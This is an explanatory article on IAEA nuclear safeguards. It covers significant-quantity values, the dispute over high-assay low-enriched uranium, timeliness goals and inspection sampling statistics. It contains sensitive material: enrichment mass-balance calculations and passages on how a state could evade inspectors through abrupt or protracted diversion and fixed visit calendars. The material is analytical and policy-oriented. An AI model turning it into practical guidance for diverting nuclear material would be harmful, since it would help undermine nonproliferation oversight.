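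Getting the inspected states to agree was also a problem. A lower SQ would have burdened declared plants in the countries with the biggest civil programmes most. Germany, Japan and Canada already took up about 46% of the safeguards budget, although few observers suspected any of them of building weapons. The IAEA's Statute forbids discrimination between members, so the agency could not have applied a stricter value only to the countries that worried it. Japan and Germany would therefore have had to accept more intrusive checks under a rule aimed at other countries.

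Part of the difficulty in lowering the amounts was that plants could not measure their plutonium precisely enough. Cochran used Tokai, a small Japanese reprocessing plant, as an example. To detect a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, the uncertainty in the plant's plutonium balance (its standard deviation) must be below about 2.4 kg. For a loss of 1 kg, it must be below about 300 g. Tokai's uncertainty was about 8 kg over a year, so its annual accounts could not meet even the existing standard. Cochran concluded that the IAEA cannot adequately safeguard such plants. Others would conclude that a 1 kg goal is pointless there, because no affordable increase in inspection would meet it.

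The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that if the IAEA adopted a goal it could not meet, the agency might have to "sound the alarm" more often, announcing that it could not rule out a diversion when nobody had diverted anything. The IAEA could avoid this by separating its estimate of what a weapon takes from its detection goal. It could publish a lower SQ as its best estimate and state openly that at certain plants it aims to detect only a loss of several SQs, as it had already accepted for low-enriched uranium. The drawback is political, because governments would have to admit publicly how much plutonium could leave a large plant without showing up in the accounts.

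A better reason to leave the values alone is that the money might do more good elsewhere. More precise accounts of declared plutonium would not have exposed Iraq's secret programme. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that ruling out hidden facilities was probably more important than making small improvements at known ones, but it warned that lax checks at known plants would make diversion more attractive. The IAEA largely took this course. Its 93+2 reform programme, which Pellaud mentioned, gave inspectors more freedom to look for undeclared facilities but left the SQ unchanged.

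In 1993 the agency also addressed part of the NRDC's case by announcing the goal of detecting a combined diversion of one SQ from all of a state's facilities. If a state held more than half an SQ of direct-use material across sites with less than one SQ each, inspectors began visiting some of those sites four times a year instead of once. This addressed the risk that a state might collect enough material for a bomb from several small stores, although the IAEA still defined that amount as 8 kg.

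### The dispute since the 1990s

Cochran restated the case in 1998 and called for values "at least" eight times lower, but later critics have not all wanted a uniform cut. Dividing every value by eight would preserve any unevenness between them. One weight covers nearly all plutonium, whatever its mix of isotopes, so it can be too loose for the most usable material and too strict for the least usable. Where a value is too strict, inspectors spend time on material that poses little risk. A more graded scale, like the one the US Department of Energy applied to its own stocks, could tighten some controls and offset this by relaxing others. But the IAEA would then have to argue with states about the quality of each batch, which a single weight was meant to avoid, and states would presumably accept the looser controls more readily than the tighter ones.

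The next challenge concerned how much harm a small bomb does rather than how much material a bomb takes. *Grim Prospect* (Lisowski, 2021), a study for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center under a US State Department contract, modelled casualties from a one-kiloton explosion in five large Middle Eastern cities. It found that such a weapon could cause as many casualties as the Hiroshima or Nagasaki bomb. Lisowski thinks the results raise questions about the credibility of the IAEA's values and suggest that inspections should be substantially more frequent.

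Lisowski's estimate of the plutonium in such a weapon, 1 to 3 kg, is the same range that Cochran and Paine gave for one kiloton in 1995, so it should not count as independent evidence. The casualty model is new. If it is roughly right, it removes one defence of the 8 kg figure, which is that only a weapon as powerful as those of 1945 would matter enough to plan for. That defence depends on which explosions the safeguards system exists to prevent, a policy question that governments could settle without learning any weapon secrets.

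Critics and officials agree that a lower SQ would mean more work. Moore and Lisowski expect more frequent inspections, while the Office of Technology Assessment thought that each visit would mostly become more intensive, with more samples and measurements, and that visits would become more frequent mainly at some small facilities. That account fits the IAEA's rules better, because the timeliness goal determines how often inspectors come. Moore's figure of twice as many inspections for an SQ of 4 kg is best read as a rough guide to total effort.

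The IAEA was still using 8 kg and 25 kg in December 2025, when Moore gave much the same explanation for keeping them as Kyd had in 1994. The IAEA is chronically short of money and would need much more to apply a lower value, so any proposal to change the number becomes "politically charged" among the member states. Moore attributes the American figure of 4 kg to different assumptions about the adversary and does not call the IAEA's value a mistake. But Moore accepts that the system arguably has a "hole" if a state could make a weapon with less material than the IAEA plans to detect. Moore wants governments to acknowledge the hole, keep reassessing it, and change the values if leaving them alone becomes too risky.

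## How different grades of uranium are made comparable

The dispute over 8 kg and 25 kg concerned material that could be used directly in a weapon. Most civil uranium would have to be enriched first, including fuel for today's power reactors, which contains 3% to 5% uranium-235. The IAEA sets one SQ of such low-enriched uranium at 75 kg of uranium-235, three times the value for highly enriched uranium (HEU). An inspector can convert any batch of enriched uranium into SQs by multiplying its weight by its enrichment, then dividing by 25 kg if the enrichment is 20% or more and by 75 kg if it is lower.

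### What the lower grades could become

One way to test the two values against each other is to work out how much weapon material a state could make from one SQ of low-enriched uranium (LEU). An enrichment plant splits its feed (F) into a smaller, richer product (P) and leftover tails (T). No uranium disappears, so F = P + T. The uranium-235 has to balance too, so F·xf = P·xp + T·xt, where each x is the share of uranium-235 in that stream. Combining the two equations gives

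P = F(xf − xt)/(xp − xt).

At the very top of the LEU range, just under 20%, one SQ is about 375 kg of uranium. If a state enriches it to 93.5% and leaves 0.25% uranium-235 in the tails, then

P = 375 × (0.20 − 0.0025)/(0.935 − 0.0025) ≈ 79 kg.

That product contains about 74 kg of uranium-235, or roughly three SQs of HEU. Cochran reached the same result in 2005. For 10 t of natural uranium, which is also one SQ, the formula gives about 49 kg, or just under two SQs of HEU.

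The amount of enrichment still needed varies much more. Engineers measure it in separative work units (SWU), using the formula P·V(xp) + T·V(xt) − F·V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). The last column of the table applies this formula to a small plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year and excludes setup time.

| One SQ of | Uranium-235 in it | Product at 93.5% | SQs of HEU | Time to make the first SQ of HEU |
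|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (10 t) | 71 kg | 49 kg | 1.8 | about 14 months |
| Uranium at 5% (1,500 kg) | 75 kg | 76 kg | 2.9 | about 4 months |
| Uranium at just under 20% (375 kg) | 75 kg | 79 kg | 3.0 | about 40 days |

The 75 kg value is thus a consistent measure of how much weapon material a state could obtain, at least from enriched uranium. It is somewhat stricter for natural uranium, because about a third of the uranium-235 stays in the tails. But the value does not reflect how soon the state could obtain the material. A state starting with uranium enriched to just under 20% has less than a tenth as much enrichment left to do as one starting with natural uranium.

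The 20 t value for depleted uranium fits less well. With the same tails, 20 t of material containing 0.3% uranium-235 yields only about 11 kg of product, less than half an SQ of HEU. A state could extract more by leaving less uranium-235 in the tails, but this would take much more enrichment work.

The case for letting one SQ of LEU contain as much uranium-235 as three SQs of HEU is that the state must still enrich the LEU, which gives inspectors another chance to catch it. The IAEA also allows a year to detect the loss of LEU, compared with a month for fresh HEU. The chance of catching the state depends on where it enriches the uranium, and is fairly good at a declared plant. Cochran quotes the safeguards specialist Marvin Miller, who thought that inspectors had become much better at detecting secret HEU production since 1995, when they began collecting particles from surfaces near the centrifuges.

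A hidden enrichment plant would be harder to detect. Miller estimated that one with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would occupy about 500 square metres and probably draw less than 100 kW of power. Centrifuges run under vacuum, so a leak mostly lets air in and releases little uranium to detect outside the plant. A plant fed with LEU can also be smaller than one fed with natural uranium. The need for further enrichment therefore gives the least protection for uranium enriched to just under 20%, because the least work remains to be hidden.

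### Why the line is at 20%

The mass of uranium needed for a weapon falls as enrichment rises, with no sudden change at 20%. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Science* that uranium can sustain a fast chain reaction from about 6% enrichment, though a weapon at that level would need a prohibitively large mass. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission, relying on studies at Los Alamos, concluded that uranium below 10% was unusable in a weapon in any quantity, while uranium between 10% and 20% had "weapon significance" if there was enough of it. The commission still allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20%, partly because reactors using less enriched fuel would cost more, but only in quantities below the significant amount.

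Its later security rules for American plants had no such condition and exempted any quantity below 20%. The reasoning is still classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the risk seemed small because few reactors used such fuel and the industry panel advising the commission expected future reactors to run on plutonium, a much better bomb material.

The United States tried to bring back the 10% line in 1977. In an October cable to its diplomats on safeguards goals, the State Department classed uranium enriched to 10% or more with the weapon materials, though it was prepared to accept a 20% threshold. For lower grades, it proposed an SQ of 75 kg of uranium-235 and considered 100 kg acceptable too. It capped the total weight of uranium at 20 t because a state could exempt that much depleted uranium from safeguards. The SQ for depleted uranium is now also 20 t.

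The NRC had not cleared the cable. In *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*, Shea and Smith (1978) told the NRC's commissioners that the numbers came mainly from the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had done no formal study and had not rigorously checked them for consistency. The NRC's staff wanted the line at 20%, to match the American domestic rules. They also thought that either the HEU value was too high or the LEU value was too low, because a state could build a device directly from HEU containing 25 kg of uranium-235 but not from any quantity of LEU.

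The mass balance supports the opposite objection, since one SQ of LEU can become three of HEU. Which objection is stronger depends on how much weight to give the enrichment step, and the Americans had not worked that out. They also sent the cable too late for the September meeting of SAGSI, the IAEA's advisory group, so it is evidence of what one influential government wanted, not of how SAGSI arrived at 75 kg.

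Any cutoff between grades creates a jump in the number of SQs. A 380 kg batch enriched to 19.75% contains 75 kg of uranium-235 and counts as one SQ. At 20%, it would contain 76 kg and count as three. Above 20%, the amount of uranium-235 in one SQ stays the same, even at the 60% enrichment Iran has reached.

### The dispute over HALEU fuel

The jump mattered less when only research reactors used small amounts of fuel enriched to close to 20%. Many new power reactors would use tonnes of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5% and just under 20%. Most designers of these reactors favour 19.75%, because more uranium-235 makes a reactor easier to design and HEU is discouraged.

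Kemp and colleagues argue that this fuel is itself weapon material. They used a simple formula from the Manhattan Project to estimate explosive yields, and concluded that uranium enriched above about 12% could make a practical weapon. At 19.75% enrichment, they estimate that between several hundred and about 1,000 kg would match or exceed the Hiroshima explosion. They warn that without new restrictions, countries using the fuel could be "only days away from a bomb". They want weapons-laboratory experts to carry out a new review, and they favour limiting power-reactor fuel to 10% or 12% enrichment. Failing that, they want HALEU in large enough quantities to have the strictest level of protection, Category I.

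In the IAEA's unit, 1,000 kg at 19.75% is 2.6 SQs and 300 kg is 0.8, so even if Kemp and colleagues are right, 75 kg is not wildly wrong. Classing HALEU as indirect-use material would be the more serious error, because inspectors would then rely on an enrichment step that the state could skip, and would allow themselves a year to detect the loss.

*On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* (Cosgrove and Read, 2024) disputes the physics, objecting that the formula was made for much more highly enriched uranium. In Cosgrove and Read's simulations, the chain reaction in HALEU grew at most about a quarter as fast as in ordinary weapon material, so the device might blow apart before it released much energy. They also show that the formula would predict a 50-kiloton explosion from 10 t of uranium enriched to 6%, a grade that Kemp and colleagues themselves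 consider impractical. These objections are a good reason to distrust the estimated yields, but they don't show that a HALEU weapon is impossible, and Cosgrove and Read don't claim that it is.

Both sides cite 1984 testimony to Congress by Carson Mark of Los Alamos. Kemp and colleagues report that Mark said uranium enriched to as little as 10% was usable in weapons. Cosgrove and Read quote more of the testimony, in which Mark said it was possible "on paper to imagine" such a weapon but that the penalties would be "quite tremendous". They write that it is nearly impossible to say how difficult the weapon would be to make without classified data, and they accept that a review is reasonable.

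They are more critical of the claim that a 10% or 12% limit would have "only modest economic consequences" for many designs. Its only support is the proceedings of a workshop on very small reactors. Fast reactors, which use neutrons that have not been slowed down, need either uranium above 12% or plutonium, so a limit might push some designers towards plutonium, which is easier to use in a bomb. Stricter protection would avoid that problem, but it would work mainly against thieves, not against a government that owned the fuel.

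The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied in an open letter that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. That record is reassuring about small reactors but is weak evidence about power reactors that hold far more fuel. The society also accused Kemp and colleagues of calling any uranium with a finite critical mass weapons-usable, but their proposed limit is well above 6%, the enrichment at which uranium begins to have a finite critical mass. Its stronger argument is that the 20% line is international, so any change should go through the IAEA rather than be made by the United States alone.

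In November 2025 Lyman, who co-wrote the *Science* article, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the newly declassified 1977 cable reinforced these concerns. The cable shows that the US government had wanted a 10% threshold after the Los Alamos studies, but it contains no new weapon calculations. Moore criticised the article's loose description of an SQ but called the article excellent and did not dispute its argument about HALEU.

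Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, proposes Category I protection for HALEU containing about 20 kg or more of uranium-235, or roughly 100 kg of uranium at 19.75% enrichment. The strictest US rules for HEU begin at 5 kg. HALEU is now completely exempt from the top category, and Lyman would replace that exemption with a graded scale. Lyman acknowledges that public reports from US laboratories describe using HALEU directly in weapons as impractical, though not impossible.

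Official responses have been limited. In January 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US weapons programme, said that it had regularly evaluated the risks of HALEU, mostly in classified reports, and was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies (NNSA, 2025). It has continued to supply the fuel. NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes diluting surplus HEU into HALEU for industry and helping companies design safeguards into their reactors.

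The NRC has gone further on theft. In June 2026 it proposed a broad rewrite of its security rules, including a provision that would make owners protect HALEU more strictly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* criticises the proposal as a whole but supports this provision. Lyman works for that organisation, so its support suggests that the provision moves in the direction he wanted. The provision would not change how the IAEA counts the fuel.

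The IAEA has kept both the 20% line and the 75 kg value. Moore described both as current in December 2025, and the IAEA (2026) still used the SQ for HEU, with its one-month deadline, in a report on Iran. The agency also scheduled a workshop on manufacturing HALEU fuels for August 2026.

### One value for nearly all plutonium

The IAEA draws no comparable line between grades of plutonium. Weapon-grade plutonium contains no more than 7% plutonium-240 and reactor-grade at least 19%, with "fuel-grade" in between. The difference matters to a weapon designer because plutonium-240 emits stray neutrons, which can set off the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion.

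The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Plutonium Isotopics* explains why all three grades of plutonium share one value. Fast neutrons can split every isotope of plutonium, so in theory a state could build a device from any grade, though its yield might be unpredictable. Uranium, by contrast, cannot sustain a fast chain reaction below about 6% enrichment. The United States announced in 1977 that it had successfully tested a device made from "reactor-grade" plutonium in 1962. This is weaker evidence than the term suggests, because in 1962 "reactor-grade" covered anything above 7% plutonium-240, and the material may have been what is now called fuel-grade.

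A 1997 US Department of Energy assessment, which Kemp and colleagues quote, provides better support. The department judged that a state using first-generation designs could get a reliable yield of "one or a few kilotons" from reactor-grade plutonium. If an explosion of that size matters, there is little reason to set a looser value for the lower grades.

The Australian office accepts that reactor-grade plutonium is dangerous but argues that the long debate about it has distracted attention from higher grades. American weapon-makers went to some trouble to avoid lower-grade plutonium, even picking out the fuel assemblies that contained weapon-grade material. Fuel that has spent little time in a reactor is also less radioactive, so a secret plant for extracting its plutonium would need less shielding and be harder to find.

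The office therefore proposed a shorter deadline and a higher detection probability for such material, and expected the cost to be modest. In late 1996, fuel in or near the weapon-grade range held only about 0.5% of the plutonium in spent light-water reactor fuel under safeguards, but that was still at least 800 kg, or 100 SQs.

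## Setting the deadline for detection

The deadline that the Australian office wanted to shorten is based on the conversion time, an estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal components of a nuclear device. A state with plutonium metal would need about a week, and one with only LEU would need months. The IAEA wants inspectors to detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time, so it sets a timeliness goal for each kind of material, which is the longest time that should pass between a diversion and its detection. Inspectors plan their visits around these goals.

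| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's Glossary, and the goals from the 2001 edition, as Cochran quoted it in 2005. For irradiated fuel and LEU, the goal equals the longest conversion time. For the materials a state could use soonest, the goal exceeds the longest conversion time. It is three to four times the conversion time for metal, and more than a week longer than the longest estimate for compounds.

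The 2022 edition no longer lists the three goals. It also no longer defines detection time as a maximum, and instead treats it as an estimate of the time available to detect a step towards a weapon. Planners can choose a target for each state, such as a given chance of detecting the loss of one SQ within a given period. But the IAEA still uses the three goals. The same edition links the frequency of routine inspections to them at all but the smallest sites, and the agency applied the one-month figure to HEU in its 2026 report on Iran.

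### Everything ready except the material

The conversion times assume that a state has already made all its other preparations, including setting up hidden workshops, having staff practise on dummy components, and building and testing the non-nuclear parts of the device. The estimates also leave out the time to move the material to the workshop and assemble the device. Most states would take longer. Assuming this preparation is still reasonable, because a state could do all of it without touching safeguarded material. Inspectors might then not have a good chance of noticing anything until the state diverted the material, when few steps would remain before it had a bomb.

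Cochran tested the shortest estimate against the Hiroshima bomb, whose other parts were ready before the United States had enough HEU. Cochran worked out from the production and shipping dates that Los Alamos made the last uranium components in nine days or less. This supports the figure of 7 to 10 days, at least for a large laboratory in wartime.

In its 1983 booklet, the IAEA put the conversion time for LEU at about a year. It now allows for as little as three months, yet its detection goal for LEU was still a year in 2001. On SAGSI's advice, the agency had chosen detection times of the same "order of magnitude" as the conversion times, by which it meant one to three times as long. Its goal for plutonium and HEU was two to three weeks in 1983 and a month by 2001. A month is about three times a conversion time of ten days, so it was about as long as that advice allowed.

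### From a goal to a calendar

The operator of a plant measures all the nuclear material in it at least once a year, and inspectors check the result. This inventory alone meets the one-year goal for LEU. For other materials, inspectors add interim checks, about every three months for a spent fuel pond and about every month for a store of fresh HEU. One SQ of fresh HEU can therefore require twelve checks a year, compared with one for an SQ of LEU.

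The safeguards agreements limit how much inspecting the IAEA can do. A reactor or a sealed store can receive at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year, so twelve visits could take about four person-days each. The smallest sites can receive only one routine inspection a year. That limit applies to sites whose holdings and annual throughput are no more than five "effective kilograms", a unit that counts plutonium by its weight and enriched uranium by its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment. At 20% enrichment, 125 kg of uranium comes to

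125 × 0.20² = 5 effective kilograms,

and contains 25 kg of uranium-235, exactly one SQ. At higher enrichments, five effective kilograms contain less than one SQ, as do 5 kg of plutonium. The limit therefore doesn't prevent monthly visits to a site that holds more than one SQ of HEU or plutonium.

A regular calendar also helps a diverter. If inspectors come on the first of every month, a state that removes material on the second has almost a month before the next visit. If they came at random times, averaging one visit a month, the chance of a visit within ten days of the diversion would be 1 − e^(−10/30), or about 28%, which is low but better than the near-zero chance under the fixed calendar. The IAEA can make some visits unannounced, but it normally gives at least 24 hours' notice before inspecting plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere.

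### Why a shorter goal is hard to meet

At plants that handle powders or liquids, the operator has to stop production for a full inventory, clean out the equipment and, ideally, put the remaining material into a form that instruments can measure accurately. The IAEA explained in 1983 that this often takes more than seven to ten days, so a plant required to do it that often would never produce anything. The practical maximum is four full inventories a year, and most operators would be reluctant to accept more than one or two. Full inventories alone can therefore reveal a loss only after three months to a year.

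This is why the IAEA does not expect a reprocessing plant to account for all its plutonium every week. The same one-month goal applies at a store, where inspectors can count containers and check seals without stopping production. The limits there are instead the number of inspectors and how many visits the state will tolerate. The IAEA allowed for these limits too, requiring only that the agency and the operator be able to meet a facility's deadline with "reasonable effort".

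Between full inventories, inspectors rely on less complete checks. Seals show that nobody has opened a container since its last measurement, so inspectors don't have to measure the contents again. Cameras suit spent fuel ponds, where little moves. In 1983 the cameras took pictures at short intervals, and inspectors reviewed the film every two to three months, often enough to meet the detection-time goal for irradiated fuel. Where plutonium or HEU was moving through a plant, inspectors took frequent partial inventories, and at some larger plants they were present continuously.

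The IAEA was also studying near-real-time accounting, in which a plant takes frequent partial inventories while it keeps running. Instruments already installed in the process take the measurements, and computers analyze them for statistical signs of a loss. This can give a warning long before the next shutdown, although measurement errors can still hide a small loss.

Inspectors get no warning from a camera until somebody looks at its pictures. Sokolski (2008), in *Falling Behind*, a study for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, criticised the IAEA for leaving cameras and other sensors unattended for 90 days or more. At most sites, the agency could not tell from Vienna whether they were switched on. Ninety days equals the detection goal for irradiated fuel and is three times the goal for fresh plutonium or HEU. Sokolski thought that sending the data to Vienna in near-real time would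 solve this problem, but not that of measuring material in bulk. The IAEA now has equipment that can send data this way, but the state has to permit it.

### Abrupt and protracted diversion

The short deadlines are meant for abrupt diversion, the removal of a whole SQ at once. In a protracted diversion, the state removes a little at a time and may take a year to collect one SQ, so the IAEA sees no need to detect each removal within weeks. Inspectors look for this kind of loss in the accounts covering the whole period between full inventories.

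This reasoning works best if the state waits until it has a full SQ before making any components. It could instead process each portion as it arrives, much as Los Alamos received its HEU in batches over about a year. Most of its components would then be finished by the day it took the last portion. A monthly check designed to detect the sudden loss of 8 kg of plutonium would be little help, because inspectors would have to notice the smaller losses while they were still adding up.

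The IAEA considered abrupt diversion the less likely of the two. A state would know that checks would expose the loss by the next inventory at the latest. It could also legally remove its material from the NPT's safeguards by withdrawing from the treaty on three months' notice. But a state that wanted a bomb before others could react would have little reason to give three months' warning. North Korea announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal was effective immediately. The IAEA did recognise that more countries would become capable of abrupt diversion as enrichment and reprocessing spread, and that it might need continuous inspection at some plants.

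### Cochran's objection

Cochran argued in 2005 that the one-month goal for unirradiated plutonium and HEU was too long, because a prepared state could finish its components before inspectors were due to notice the loss. He also thought a month was too short for governments to apply enough diplomatic pressure to stop the work, even if inspectors noticed at once. The IAEA's staff would not have time to report to the Board and the Board to report to the UN Security Council.

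Cochran wanted each detection goal set at the lower end of the material's conversion time, about a week for separated plutonium and HEU. For irradiated fuel and LEU, the right goal depended on what else the state had. A state with a reprocessing plant might be able to take plutonium that was already separated, so the longer conversion time for spent fuel would be falsely reassuring. A state with a hidden enrichment plant might need only weeks to months to make use of LEU, so a one-year goal could be far too long.

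A one-week goal would answer only half of the objection, since diplomacy would still take longer than a week. Cochran therefore concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not have an SQ of separated plutonium or HEU, or enrichment or reprocessing plants of the usual kinds. Sokolski similarly distinguished activities that the IAEA can safeguard, because it can give timely warning, from those it can only monitor. He also wanted governments to reassess the conversion times and goals, which were by then about thirty years old.

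The IAEA had set out its side of the argument in 1983, long before Cochran's paper. It aimed to make the risk of discovery high enough to deter a state from diverting material. A state would have to consider the penalties for being discovered, even if that happened after it had made its components. The Statute requires the Board to report a violation to the Security Council, but the IAEA expected the reactions of individual governments to matter more than formal sanctions.

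This is a good defence of a deadline longer than the conversion time if the state fears the consequences, but it is much weaker if the state expects a single bomb to protect it from them. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, made the same point about safeguards in general, arguing that better detection does not deter a government that thinks it can ignore or withstand the response. Roberts wanted governments to agree on penalties before any particular country broke the rules.

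### Iraq's plan of 1990

In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash programme to make a weapon from HEU that was under IAEA safeguards. The HEU was in fuel for research reactors supplied by France and Russia, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iraq Nuclear Overview*. The IAEA later estimated that Iraq could have extracted around 25 kg of HEU, or about one SQ. The programme closely resembled the abrupt diversion that the agency had thought unlikely.

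Iraq was less prepared than the IAEA assumes in its conversion times. US intelligence, quoted in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, estimated that Iraq would need six months to a year to build a device once it had the HEU, and that the device would have many problems and be too big for a missile. The IAEA's conversion times are at most three weeks for unirradiated HEU compounds and three months for irradiated fuel. They cover only making the metal components, so they are not directly comparable with the US estimate, but Iraq clearly had much more left to do than that.

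If inspectors had kept to the goals, they would probably have found the fuel missing months before Iraq had a bomb, so Cochran's complaint that a month is too long would not have mattered much in this case. The complaint that diplomacy takes longer is harder to dismiss, because Iraq was already under international pressure to leave Kuwait and had not done so. A report of missing fuel might mainly have warned the governments preparing for war.

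How often inspectors had to visit depended partly on how a state divided its fuel among sites. Until 1993, a site with less than one SQ might receive only one visit a year, even if the state held more elsewhere. Iraq's HEU came from more than one reactor, so a rule applied to each site separately might not have accounted for the danger of combining the stocks. Roberts judges that the IAEA formally met its timeliness goals in Iraq, but notes that the detailed evaluations are not public. Inspectors could meet those goals by checking the declared fuel on time, without knowing what Iraq planned to do with it or what it was doing at places they did not visit.

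Routine inspections did not uncover the crash programme. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, the revelations came from the much wider inspection rights that the Security Council granted after the war. The IAEA Bulletin reported in 1992 that inspectors had quickly located most of the safeguarded material. Iraq had moved the irradiated HEU at the height of the bombing and buried it in pits on farmland, and it readily showed inspectors the pits.

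The IAEA later addressed divided stocks with its 1993 goal for combined diversions, and it put more effort into finding undeclared sites. Neither change helps when inspectors lack access. By early September 2025, the IAEA (2025) had received no accounting reports on any of Iran's safeguarded facilities since the military attacks on the country that year. It inspected the Bushehr power plant in late August but had lost access to most other safeguarded sites. The agency warned that the longer it could not verify Iran's declared material, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about that material.

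### Fewer visits under the additional protocol

The search for undeclared sites also gave the IAEA a reason to visit some declared sites less often. In 1997 its Board approved a model additional protocol, an agreement that gives the agency more information about a state's nuclear activities and access to more places. When a state has such a protocol in force and the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, the agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999.

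The 2001 Glossary allowed longer timeliness goals for states where the IAEA had good reason to believe there were no hidden workshops. The short conversion times assume that a state already has such workshops. A state without them would have to build them after the diversion, or beforehand at the risk of discovery, and either way inspectors would have more time. The IAEA can therefore reduce its checks at certain facilities in these states below the standard level, a system it calls integrated safeguards.

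The protocol can reveal hidden work. When South Korea ratified its protocol in 2004, it disclosed that it had failed to report nuclear material used in enrichment experiments as recently as 2000. But the broader conclusion depends on what the IAEA can find, and the agency might miss a small hidden workshop. Roberts warned that a patient state could earn fewer inspections by accepting the protocol and then divert material between visits. Unannounced visits reduce that risk but don't remove it. If the IAEA made four visits a year at random times, a state would still have about a 72% chance of having no visit in a given month.

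Roberts suspected that money would drive the reductions as much as confidence would. Between 1987 and 2010, the number of SQs under safeguards grew fivefold while inspection days stayed roughly constant. Members expected the protocol to cost no more than the old system, although it added analysis and sampling. Cochran and Roberts both reported that the IAEA had often failed to meet even the ordinary goals because it lacked resources. Cochran also blamed resistance from member states.

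The IAEA (2014) told its members that checking material accounts in the field would remain at the core of safeguards even as it planned more of its work state by state, and that it would treat all states with the same type of agreement consistently. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, reported that the guidelines for integrated safeguards still required inspectors to meet minimum quantity and timeliness goals, but that the IAEA's annual safeguards report no longer showed whether they had done so (FDD, 2017). In 2010 the agency also stopped reporting how well it was verifying direct-use material, which has the shortest deadlines.

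## Setting the odds of detection

The significant quantity (SQ) and the timeliness goal set how large a loss inspectors look for and how soon they should find it. How much of a plant's material they check depends on how sure they want to be. In its 1983 booklet, the IAEA aimed for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion and less than a 5% chance of a false alarm. These targets are fairly easy to meet for sealed cans and fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count. They are much harder to meet for powders and liquids, and at the largest plants inspectors cannot meet them for a loss of one SQ using the accounts alone.

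### Checking a sample of cans

Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans, each containing 100 g of plutonium. A state that wanted 8 kg, or one SQ, could empty 80 of the cans and refill them with something else. Because a single dummy would expose the diversion, inspectors only have to measure enough randomly chosen cans to have a good chance of picking one of the 80.

If inspectors measure n cans out of N, each dummy has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. If there are D dummies, the chance that they all escape is about (1 − n/N)^D. Inspectors set this equal to β, the chance they accept of missing the diversion, and solve for n:

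n = N(1 − β^(1/D)).

For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1, so

n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/80)) ≈ 28.4,

and inspectors measure 29 cans. With a smaller SQ, the state has to replace fewer cans, and inspectors have to measure more of them to find one.

| Significant quantity | Cans a state must empty | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 80 | 29 | 37 |
| 4 kg | 40 | 56 | 73 |
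| 1 kg, as the NRDC proposed | 10 | 206 | 259 |

The formula slightly overstates how many cans inspectors must check, because it treats each dummy's chance of escaping detection as independent of the others. For 90% detection, an exact calculation gives 28, 55 and 205 cans, one fewer in each case. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute* compares the IAEA's own approximate formula with the exact odds. It finds that the exact method saves at most three samples in any case that matters for safeguards, though even that may be worthwhile if each sample is expensive.

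Halving the SQ roughly doubles the number of checks, which fits Moore's estimate of the extra work a 4 kg SQ would require. The number of checks also grows with the size of the store. With 10,000 cans instead of 1,000, inspectors would need 284 checks to have the same chance of finding at least one of the 80 dummies. The formula works for anything inspectors can count and test one by one, including AI chips.

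A sample planned around 8 kg also gives some protection against smaller losses. If inspectors measured 37 cans, they would have a nearly 80% chance of detecting the loss of 4 kg and just over a 30% chance of detecting the loss of 1 kg. The IAEA's assurance that detection has no sharp cutoff is less comforting for a plant that relies on its accounts, because the odds fall faster there than at a store.

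If an instrument can measure every item automatically, inspectors do not need to sample. A 2015 article in the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management describes a measuring station that the IAEA was exploring for enrichment plants. The station would identify and measure every cylinder of uranium passing through, which the agency has too few staff and too little money to do by hand.

A state could also take a little from many cans. If it removed 10 g from each of 800 cans, inspectors would almost certainly pick one of them, but they would then have to notice that it was 10% short. The statistical manual that the IAEA (1982) wrote for its inspectors therefore assigns quick tests to large defects and more accurate measurements to medium ones. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, worked out sample sizes for the accurate measurements. With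 these, the chance of detection depends only on the total amount falsified, however the state spreads it across the cans. If the shortage in each can is too small for the instruments to measure, inspectors have to look for the loss in the plant's overall accounts.

### What happens after an alarm

Inspectors treat an alarm as the start of an inquiry. In 1982 the IAEA carried out almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities. It found numerous anomalies every year, most of them minor and usually caused by printing errors, misunderstandings, measurement errors or broken instruments. The agency says it resolved all of them. It therefore uses the 5% figure only to calculate how many samples to take, and expects the rate of false accusations to be far lower.

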